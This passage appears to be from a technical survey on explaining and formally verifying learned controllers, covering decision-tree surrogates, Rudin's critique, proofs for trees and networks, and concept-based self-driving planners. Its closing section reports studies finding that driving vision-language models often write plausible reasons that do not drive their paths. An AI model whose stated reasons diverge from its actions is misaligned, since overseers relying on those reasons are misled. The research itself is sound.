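None of the four measures tests whether the surrogate uses the same inputs as the network. As the vessel nears the berth, its distance to the berthing point shrinks along with its distance to the closest obstacle, the quay. A tree could therefore attribute the vessel's slowing to the first distance when the network was responding to the second. The tree and the network would agree until another boat moored nearby and became the closest obstacle.

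One check is to change the inputs that an explanation identifies as important and see how the network's behavior changes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove those inputs and measure how much performance falls. A large fall suggests that the network needs those inputs, especially if removing the others has little effect. But removing an input can create impossible states, as LIME and SHAP can, and the network may fail only because it wasn't trained on such states. A developer can reduce this problem by testing realistic changes, such as adding a moored boat to the simulation.

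Some explanation methods can be misled, so an explanation that looks sensible still needs a check against the model itself.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that such checks can't rescue the approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can read from the start. Her argument about fidelity goes as follows:

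1. An explanation that was completely faithful to the original model would compute the same thing. Nobody would then need the original, because the explanation could replace it.
2. If the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.
3. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. If users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't rely on any of them, or on the model being explained.
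4. Even an explanation that gives the same outputs may use different inputs, and so give the wrong reasons.

Rudin's example for the last step is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such programs use. A model could therefore reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

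Rudin also denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results, however, helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. An unreadable model with a separate explanation also gives engineers two models to debug instead of one.

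Her examples are mostly forecasts from tables of data. The docking network is similar in that its nine inputs are meaningful, but its commands also determine its next inputs. Her evidence therefore doesn't show that a policy trained to be readable would dock as well as the network.

### Replies to Rudin

The first two steps of her argument seem right for a surrogate meant to describe the whole controller. But an explanation can be narrower. The statement "Within 10 metres of the quay, the network never commands more than 50 kilonewtons" could be exactly true without reproducing the network. The counterfactual answers for the docking controller also avoid the problem, because the program runs the network on the suggested state to find its output.

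Users can also find out when a surrogate is wrong about a command. The seafarer's docking display could withhold the explanation when the gap between the surrogate's command and the controller's, which the developer's display already shades, is too large. This answers the third step of Rudin's argument well, but not the fourth, since two models can give the same command for different reasons.

Some philosophers reply that a false model can still be useful. Páez makes this case in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), drawing on the role of idealised models in science. The ferry's planner is useful in this way because its engineers know that it ignores drift and allow for that. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) requires that people know where and how an explanation departs from the model. A surrogate with high average fidelity doesn't meet this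 requirement unless people also know where and how it errs.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites studies in which explanations had practical benefits. In one, heat maps made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists became more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. The paper also cites studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a system or perform worse than without them.

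These mixed results are a reason to test each display with the people who will use it. They don't help a certifier who wants to rule out dangerous commands, because an explanation that improves decisions on average may still be wrong in a state where the controller issues one.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model describes the model, not the world. They are writing about scientific discovery, where researchers want to learn how nature works. This limit matters less to an engineer who wants to know what a controller does, but it applies again if the engineer draws conclusions about the harbour. If a faithful surrogate showed that the docking network ignores sideways speed, the engineer could not conclude that sideways speed is safe to ignore when docking.

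## Can a readable controller replace the network and be proved safe?

Rudin would have the readable model make the decisions itself. A tree that steers the vessel must steer well enough, and a certifier will want evidence that it is safe. For a small tree, that evidence can come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system has a stated property in every case covered by the model used in the proof.

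### A proof with three checks

Suppose a cart runs on a track two metres long, and *x* is its distance in metres from the middle. At each step, a command *u* moves it to

*x*⁺ = *x* + 0.1*u*

A decision tree with three leaves sets the command. The table shows the cart's motion under each leaf, assuming the cart starts the step on the track.

| Leaf | Command | *x* before the step | *x* after the step |
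|---|---|---|---|
| *x* above 0.05 | −1 | 0.05 to 1 | −0.05 to 0.9 |
| *x* below −0.05 | 1 | −1 to −0.05 | −0.9 to 0.05 |
| Anything between | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

Whichever leaf applies, the cart ends the step between −1 and 1. The same argument holds for every later step, so a cart that starts on the track never leaves it. Engineers call a range like this an invariant set.

The proof covers infinitely many starting positions with three checks. It doesn't show that the tree is useful, since a tree that always commanded 0 would also keep the cart on the track. Developers often also want a proof that the machine reaches its goal.

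### When the proof also covers the network

Now suppose the network steers the cart and the tree only imitates it. The proof still holds if the network's command is within some distance δ of the tree's in every state on the track. In the first leaf, the network's command is then at most −1 + δ, so

*x*⁺ ≤ 1 + 0.1(−1 + δ) = 0.9 + 0.1δ

This stays at or below 1 if δ ≤ 1. The second leaf gives the same limit by symmetry. Leaving the track any other way, such as by overshooting the far end in one step, would require an error above 9.5, so δ ≤ 1 is enough.

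A small average error between the tree and the network is not enough to prove the network safe. Suppose the network copies the tree everywhere except between 0.99 and 1, where it commands 1 instead of −1. The error is 2 on half a percent of the track, so the average is 0.01, a hundredth of the permitted distance. But a cart at 0.995 would move to 1.095 and fall off. For the same reason, the average errors of the docking trees, however low, can't support a proof about the docking network.

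Wind or friction would use up part of the margin. If a disturbance can push the cart by up to *w* at each step, the condition becomes 0.1δ + *w* ≤ 0.1. With a disturbance of 0.04, δ can be at most 0.6.

Trees also have a disadvantage here that more training can't remove. This tree's command jumps from 0 to −1 at *x* = 0.05. An ordinary neural network's output changes continuously, so it can't match the jump, and δ must be at least half its size, or 0.5. If two neighbouring leaves of a docking tree differed by 40 kilonewtons at their boundary, δ would be at least 20 kilonewtons for that thruster. A developer could allow larger errors in states far from danger, but would then need a separate limit for each region.

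Someone also has to prove that the network stays within δ, which means bounding its output over every leaf. An engineer with those bounds could check directly whether *x* + 0.1*u* stays between −1 and 1, and might not need the tree.

Researchers sometimes replace this step with sampling. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of cooperating robots into trees and verified the trees. When they then ran the original networks in randomly chosen simulations, the safety results deviated by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful statistical evidence about the networks, but the proof covers only the trees.

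### What VIPER's trees were proved to do

Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree distilled with VIPER never loses a toy version of Pong, but only after repairing it. In the game, a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to stop a bouncing ball from dropping out. The state has five numbers, for the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests.

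The proof resembles the one for the cart. If a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the game can never end. Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's motion and the tree's rules as linear inequalities. They then used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for a game in which the ball did not return within that limit.

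Z3 found a losing game. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues used this counterexample to find a region where the tree's command was clearly poor, and they added a test at the top of the tree to give a safer command there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked. With either repair, Z3 showed in under five seconds that no losing game remained. The original network did not lose from that starting position, but the researchers could not tell whether it lost from others.

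This is a good argument for readable controllers, because an engineer could fix the tree by hand without retraining it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) automates a similar process for controllers that can be represented exactly as logic circuits. Its method uses a failed proof to determine what must change, then patches the controller locally.

The proofs for cart-pole are much narrower. Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree keeps the pole from falling too far for the first ten steps, although a full run lasts 200. They also replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

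The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles into the upright position. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both had earned the maximum reward anyway, because it required only that the pole stay above a certain height. The researchers had to distill a different tree from a conventional optimal controller. Its stability proof covers only states within 0.03 of the target in each variable. All of those states belong to one leaf with a linear formula, so the proof is in effect about a linear controller, which engineers could analyse long before neural networks.

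The researchers had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they could not attempt a safety proof. They instead measured robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change before the command does, though a robust command can still be wrong. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree with 769 nodes. On a comparable network, Reluplex, a network verifier of the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and did not finish the remaining one within an hour. Verifiers have improved a lot since 2018.

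### Trees in continuous time

A proof that covers only the moments when the controller issues a command can miss unsafe states in between. A drone might leave its safety corridor after one command and return before the next. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents the first method that also covers the time between commands for systems controlled by decision trees.

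They also proved that if the machine may run for ever, no algorithm can always decide whether a tree keeps it safe and brings it to its goal. This holds even when each command only sets how fast the state changes, because such a system can simulate any computer program. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, can take exponentially long.

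These are worst cases, and many particular trees are much easier. The algorithm follows a set of states instead of a single one:

1. It passes the set down the tree. If a test has the same answer for the whole set, the set takes that branch. Otherwise the program cuts the set in two.
2. For each piece, it computes an enclosure, a set that is certain to contain every state the machine could pass through while the leaf's command is in force.
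3. It repeats this for the next command, until it reaches the time limit.
4. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, and the last ones lie inside the goal, the proof is complete.

The cart shows how such an analysis can sometimes cover unlimited time. If the cart starts between 0.2 and 0.3, it is between 0.1 and 0.2 after one step and between 0 and 0.1 after two. The test at 0.05 then splits this range in two. The upper part moves to between −0.05 and 0, and the lower part stays where it is. Both parts are now in the middle leaf, where the cart stays still, so the program finds no new states and the result holds for all later steps.

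Schilling and colleagues tested the method on trees distilled from networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved, from a given set of starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | 177 | It stays in its corridor and reaches the end within 30 commands |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays up for ever |
| Acrobot | 7 and 9 | The free end of the arm swings up to the goal height |
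| Mountain Car, in discrete time | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps |

The quadrotor has six state variables. An earlier team verified the network that this tree imitates, but had to divide the starting states into 16 groups, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for all the starting states at once. They report the time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another, both much shorter than the time needed for the network.

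With 89 leaves and 30 commands, the number of pieces could in theory reach about 3 × 10⁵⁸. The analysis was feasible because most sets fell entirely on one side of each test. In the researchers' experience, how often a set straddles a boundary matters more than the size of the tree. Trees are not always easier to verify than networks. A network usually gives similar commands in similar states, which keeps the set together, whereas a tree can send neighbouring states in opposite directions. The researchers could not verify a tree for cart-pole when the pole started hanging down. They also concede that the tasks they did verify were simple control tasks.

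### Trees trained without a network to copy

A developer can also train the tree itself by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because training usually works by making small adjustments, and a small change to a yes-or-no test often has no effect. Earlier researchers trained trees with soft tests, which blend both branches, and then hardened them into yes-or-no tests. Hardening could ruin the controller. In one lane-keeping task, a soft tree scored 470 and its hardened version about −39,800.

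Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* by using hard tests throughout. Their program chooses each command with the hard tree but calculates parameter updates as if the tests were soft. Each test uses one input, and each leaf holds a linear formula that the developer can restrict to one or two inputs. They call the result an interpretable continuous control tree.

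The table compares trees whose leaf formulas each use two inputs with trees distilled by DAgger and with the best of three ordinary networks. Each cell gives the return, then the number of parameters. In the last three tasks, a car must keep simulated traffic flowing smoothly.

| Task | Trained as a tree | Distilled tree | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000; 29 | 777; 94 | 1,000; 79 |
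| Lunar Lander | 258; 101 | 185; 126 | 299; 68,610 |
| Lane keeping | 459; 125 | 395; 46 | 478; 69,377 |
| Ring road, one lane | 122; 125 | 122; 46 | 122; 151 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,280; 205 | 1,249; 122 | 1,240; 3,266 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,089; 125 | 1,114; 46 | 1,104; 73,473 |

The trees are clearly competitive with the networks on these tasks. On the multi-lane road, the tree's advantage over the best of the three networks is about 3 percent. The paper's headline figure of 33 percent is the advantage over their average. The claim of 300 to 600 times fewer parameters also depends on a favorable comparison, in this case with very large networks. On lane keeping, a network with only 127 parameters scored 475, more than the tree of about the same size.

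Direct training wasn't always better than distillation, for example on the figure-eight road. The distilled trees were also at a disadvantage because they had constant leaves. When Paleja and colleagues restricted their directly trained trees to constant leaves too, each approach did better on three of the six tasks.

They also simulated two real American highways. On a stretch of Interstate 94, the best tree, with four leaves and 49 parameters, completed ten test runs without a collision, a hard brake or an unsafe lane change. A network with 862 parameters did the same, while one with 71,426 had a collision. But the other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, so being readable did not make them safe. Ten clean runs show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the tree would fail in fewer than about 26 percent of runs. In a physical demonstration, a tree drove one of 14 small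 robots around a figure-eight track.

In a user study, 34 people worked out the controller's commands by hand from a tree, from the same rules written as a paragraph, or from a network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were faster with the tree or the paragraph than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret. Adding a picture of the traffic didn't help. The study shows that people could follow small trees, but it didn't test whether they could find a dangerous rule.

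Paleja and colleagues say that their trees can be verified in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of inputs. The check finds the range of commands for a given range of inputs. An engineer could use it to confirm, for example, that the car never accelerates hard when a person is within five metres. It doesn't cover how the car moves from one step to the next. For the cart on its track, the same check would show that every command is −1, 0 or 1, but not that the cart stays on the track.

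### One formula for each region

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, train a network that can be written out exactly as a list of formulas. They divide the state space into boxes and tell the network only which box the machine is in. The network then outputs the coefficients of a linear formula, which turns the exact state into a command. Since the coefficients are the same throughout a box, a developer can run the network once per box after training, write down the formulas and discard the network. In one example with two inputs and four boxes, the formula for the box where both inputs are positive is roughly

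*a* = −0.30 − 1.90*x*₁ − 1.94*x*₂

There is no gap between the readable version and the network, so there is no δ to prove. In Tian and colleagues' training results, these controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks and performed about as well with noisy inputs.

The researchers verified their controllers on eight tasks, most of them with several sizes of network, and succeeded in all 26 cases. Of two tools for ordinary networks, Polar succeeded in 20 cases and Verisig 2.0 in 9. Verisig could not handle one of the two types of network, which accounts for 12 of its failures.

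The reported speedup of up to 438 times comes from a single case with three state variables, where the paper's method took 3.3 seconds and Verisig took 1,443 on one processor core. Polar took 157 seconds on the same case, 48 times as long as the paper's method, but only 1.4 times as long in the easiest cases. The tools also verified different controllers, so the speedups reflect the benefit of choosing a simpler controller more than the benefit of a better verifier.

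The largest task was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Tian and colleagues verified 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other two tools had completed only two steps of an ordinary network after two hours. However, the quadrotor's controller used a single box, so it is just three linear formulas with 13 coefficients each, which is closer to the ferry's nine gains than to a neural network. This suggests that the task never needed a more complicated controller. Cart-pole, whose controller used 16 boxes, is better evidence for the method.

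### Pruning a tree that is too large

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune distilled trees in small steps. Their program runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, removes the least-visited nodes and runs the tree again. It keeps the change only if the return is still high enough, and records every accepted change so reviewers can trace the pruning.

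Ringer and Tokic say that each change must pass a non-inferiority test. In statistics, such a test shows with a stated confidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin, but the rule they give only compares average returns with a tolerance. Suppose the original tree scores 200, the tolerance for each step is 10 and the lowest acceptable score is 160. A change that lowers the score to 190 passes, and so does the next one, which lowers it to 180. The tree can lose 40 points this way without any single change exceeding the tolerance.

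Noise in the scores weakens the rule further. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous commands, the tree's average score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. The spread around these averages was between about 90 and 165 points, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A tree with 32 leaves that still lands the spacecraft would be an improvement, but the developer should test it on many new runs before relying on it.

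Pruning by visit count is also a concern for a safety-critical machine, because a branch that handles a failed thruster may be one of the least visited in the tree. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used nodes are crucial and check the return to protect them, but this check can protect them only if the emergency occurs in the test runs. Any earlier safety proof would have to be repeated for the pruned tree.

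### Verifying the network directly

If someone could prove that the network itself was safe, there would be no need to replace it. This is hard because small overestimates build up from step to step. Suppose a network controlling the cart computes *u* = −*x*, and the cart starts between 0 and 1. After one step the cart is actually between 0 and 0.9, and after two steps it is between 0 and 0.81.

A crude analysis first bounds the network's output between −1 and 0. It then combines every command in that range with every starting position, including pairs that never occur, such as *x* = 1 with *u* = 0. The resulting positions range from −0.1 to 1 after the first step and from −0.2 to 1.01 after the second. The analysis can no longer rule out that the cart leaves the track, although the cart is moving towards the middle.

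According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods often had large errors of this kind. Better tools track how the command depends on the state, or divide the starting states into smaller pieces. But dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 combinations for two variables and a trillion for twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that the most precise methods still scale poorly for this reason, and tries to reduce the work by also reasoning backwards.

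Checking a network on its own is much easier than checking it together with a moving machine. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes the difference to the interaction between the two, especially when the equations of motion are nonlinear, and aims to combine both kinds of check in one scalable method. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to use a leading network verifier on control problems, and finds that it scales much better than general-purpose logic solvers. For example, the verifier can check a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that proves stability if it always falls as the machine approaches its target.

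Another option is to train the network so that properties of its behaviour can be proved. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller together with a mathematical certificate, because exact verification after training is hard to scale to deep networks and large state spaces. A developer who only needs a proof may therefore not need a readable controller. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes verifiers that can prove a property of a trained network, find a counterexample or list the unsafe regions.

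### What replacement costs

The loss of performance depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic distilled ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. These are five of the results before any pruning:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous commands | 262 | 236 |
| Half Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
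| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the two running and walking tasks, the tree earned roughly half the network's return. Ringer and Tokic attribute this to the limit on the number of leaves. Bastani and colleagues had kept 96 percent of a network's return on Half Cheetah with a much larger tree, but their network scored only 4,189, less than Ringer and Tokic's tree did. The percentage of return kept therefore depends as much on the network's score as on the tree's.

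The proofs cover the easier tasks in this range. The distilled trees that Schilling and colleagues verified had at most 177 nodes and six state variables, and the 12-variable quadrotor needed only three linear formulas. None of these studies proved a walking robot safe. Docking would be harder to verify than most of these tasks, since a typical run lasts 800 steps and the direction to the closest obstacle can change abruptly as the vessel moves. The simulator also has no wind, so even a complete proof would apply only to calm water.

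The existing docking trees cannot be proved safe, because they hit the harbour boundary in one test. A verifier might still find other starting points that lead to a collision, and the developer could then repair the tree, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong player.

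## What can be explained when the controller works from camera images?

A docking tree can test whether the vessel is within 15 metres of an obstacle because the network receives that distance as an input, but a network that steers from a camera receives only pixels. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million numbers. A linear formula for a single command would need a coefficient for each of them, 37 times as many as the docking network has parameters.

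Tests on individual pixels would explain nothing, even in a tree that used only a few of them. For example, a tree might test whether the red value of a pixel near the middle of the image is above 120, but that pixel could show a brake light in one image, a brick wall in the next and a pedestrian's coat in a third. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view turns by one degree, the whole scene shifts by about 30 pixels. Feature attribution has a similar limitation. A heat map can show that a driving network responded to the area around a parked van, but not whether it responded to the van's distance, its colour or the gap beside it.

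The tree methods need meaningful quantities as input, so they don't work directly on cars or robot arms whose networks turn images straight into motion. Someone first has to supply those quantities, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong by giving the tree seven numbers extracted from the screen.

### Naming the objects first

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, automated this step for 13 games. The network still plays from pixels, but the surrogate receives a list of objects:

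1. The program takes the most common colour in the frame as the background.
2. It groups touching pixels of the same colour into objects, known in games as sprites.
3. It records each object's position, and uses the change since the previous frame as its velocity.
4. It fits an ordinary decision tree that predicts the network's command from these quantities.

The table shows how often the tree chose the same command as the network on new runs of eight of the games. In the version with random repeats, the game repeats the previous command a quarter of the time. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

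| Game | Agreement | Agreement with random repeats | Network's command changed when key objects changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Pong | 90% | 84% | 93% |
| Seaquest | 99% | 73% | 77% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Asterix | 96% | 67% | 41% |
| Demon Attack | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| Boxing | 58% | 76% | 86% |

The first column probably overstates how well the trees agree with the network. The new runs differed from the training runs only in how many steps the network waited at the start, so many of their states may have been nearly identical to those in training. With random repeats, which make the runs more varied, agreement in Space Invaders fell by a third.

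Errors arise when the program builds the list. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so the program treats them as a single new object whenever they touch. In Boxing, the moving arms produce many shapes, and the program counts each one as a different object. The list also gives the position of each boxer but not the distance between them, which Sieusahai and Guzdial think the network relies on.

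Objects on a road don't have uniform colours, so a developer would need a trained detector, which can miss a pedestrian or report one who isn't there. The detector also discards most of the image, whereas the objects and background in the Atari games still add up to the complete frame. The network may therefore respond to something the detector doesn't record. For example, a network might slow down on wet roads when the detector lists only vehicles, people and signs. If wet roads in the records usually came with heavy traffic, the tree would show the slowing as a response to the car ahead.

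To test whether the network used the same objects as the surrogate, Sieusahai and Guzdial took 200 states from each of 13 games and looked for the change to the objects that most altered the surrogate's prediction. For this test, the surrogate was a set of 100 trees instead of one. When they gave the altered states to the network, its command changed in 72 percent of cases on average across the games. This tests the network itself, but it lacks a control. Altering unimportant objects by a similar amount might also have changed many commands, so it is hard to tell how well the surrogate identified the objects the network used.

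### Building concepts into the network

Developers can also make the network's decision pass through quantities that people have named. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the self-driving car company Motional, did this on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

Their planner doesn't see camera images. A separate perception system gives it a list of objects, and the planner produces 146 candidate paths. For each path *i*, a large network computes *z*ᵢ, a list of numbers that nobody can read, and a final layer turns it into a score for how human-like the path is. The car follows the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones:

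- original planner: score = *R*(*z*ᵢ)
- with concepts: *c*ᵢ = *C*(*z*ᵢ), then score = *R*′(*c*ᵢ)

*C* is a classifier that estimates how strongly each of eight or ten concepts applies, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The researchers trained *C* on labelled driving scenarios and trained *R*′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged and called the design CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network).

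In simulation, the driving results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 percent. On average, the concept classifier found 77 percent of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23 percent of its detections were correct.

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because *R*′ receives only the concept scores. This guarantees that the scores determine the choice of path, but not that each score measures the concept it is named after. Because *C* and *R*′ were trained together, a "stopped vehicle" score of 0.3 instead of 0.2 could carry information about something else, such as the width of the road. The car drove as well as before even though the concepts were often wrong, which suggests that the scores may carry such extra information. *R*′ is also a neural network, but it has so few inputs that a developer could fit a small tree to it.

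The researchers showed the scores to a safety driver on a private track, where three events surprised them:

| What the car did | What the display showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped just before a passenger pickup zone, which the driver took to be the reason | "Close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles. The score fell and the car drove on. |
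| Braked beside a traffic cone, which the driver blamed | "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none | The researchers removed the cone. The car braked in the same place, with a similar score. |
| Stopped safely for a cyclist every time | "Close to cyclist" below 1 percent | The driver became more cautious and started later tests at lower speeds. |

The parked-vehicle case is weaker evidence for the design than it appears, because the concept classifier ran beside the original scoring layer and had no influence on the car. The explanation was therefore post-hoc. The cone test did use the causal layer, and it showed convincingly that the cone wasn't the cause. A more direct test would set the "stopped vehicle" score to zero inside the network and check whether the planner still braked. CW-Net makes this easy, but the track tests changed the scene instead.

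The cyclist case is the most useful for safety. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists as inputs, and it chose paths on which the car would have hit the rider. The car stopped only because a separate backup system braked, so an engineer who looked only at the outcome would have passed the planner.

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped other people. After seeing them for the three track events, 8 of 9 Motional employees and 27 of 30 members of the public moved towards the correct reason for the car's behaviour. In a larger study, 99 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. About half the participants also saw concept scores, and the rest saw speed and steering data. In surprising situations, those who saw concept scores predicted the car's behaviour better, by 0.6 standard deviations.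 In ordinary situations, they understood its behaviour about half a standard deviation worse, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A human drove in all the Las Vegas recordings while CW-Net ran in the background, so the study shows that people can use the scores, but it can't show that the scores explained the driving.

The researchers expect the method to extend to networks that drive directly from images. This would require concept labels for a very large number of scenes, and the network's explanations could include only reasons that someone had labeled.

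### Asking the model for its reasons

Some recent driving models produce explanations in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs text about the scene and a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model of this kind that generates a short "chain of causation", for example that the car should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. NVIDIA built a training set of these explanations using automatic labelling and human checks, and used reinforcement learning to make the model's explanations agree with its driving. In September 2026 Motional released nuReasoning, a data set for training models to reason about rare situations.

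A written explanation needs no list of objects or fixed set of concepts, and anyone can read it. But a model can learn to write plausible reasons and drive well without using those reasons to drive. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found only minor differences in planning scores. Removing data on the car's own motion and its route caused large drops in those scores.

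*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) removed the reasoning from trained models. Planning improved slightly for Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and got slightly worse for OneVL. The reasoning text therefore contributes little to how well these models drive. It could still influence which path they take, and testing that requires changing what the text says.

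### Changing the reason and watching the car

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four models. They took the text a model had written, edited it, fed it back with the same images, and measured how far the new path was from the original. Any edit might move the path a little, even one that kept the meaning. They therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

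effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. The last column of the table gives the shift from blanking the cameras instead, with nothing subtracted. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
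|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Replacing the text with a row of dots moved AutoVLA's path by 0.39 to 0.44 metres and ORION's by 0.19 metres, more than any edit that changed the meaning. ORION's result is unsurprising because its planner receives a separate internal signal instead of the written text.

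Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its text. Changing the decision in the text moved the path by about half a metre or more, while deleting the text had almost no effect. According to Manalu and colleagues, this model had reinforcement learning after its initial training, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not. Such training may therefore strengthen the link between text and path.

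Manalu and colleagues describe the link as weak even in Alpamayo-1.5, because the largest effect of editing the text is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car with no images has lost nearly everything it needs. The car may also have relied on the images when they conflicted with the edited text. If the text describes a clear road while the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should brake. A car that followed every edited reason would be easier to explain, but it would be dangerous whenever its written reason was wrong.

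They also checked whether the models went the way they said they would, with no edits to the text:

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. The measure may underrate them because it uses only the end of the path. A car that moves slightly left around a truck can still end up on the right if the road bends right. Manalu and colleagues don't separate such small movements from turns.

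AutoVLA's high score doesn't show that its reasons cause its driving either. It receives navigation instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. The editing test supports this reading, since rewriting the decision moved the path by only 20 to 26 centimetres on average.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that the model had given as a reason, along with its shadows and reflections. The model's new text no longer mentioned the object, so the reasons depend on what the camera shows. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to move right around a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how many such mismatches they found.

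Other groups' results partly agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions but ORION's does not. It also cites an experiment that disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the written reason also changed. This is weaker evidence that the reason affects the path, because a large disturbance could change both independently.

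*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and found that its path didn't change, but tested this in only one scene. The main test asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 percent, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

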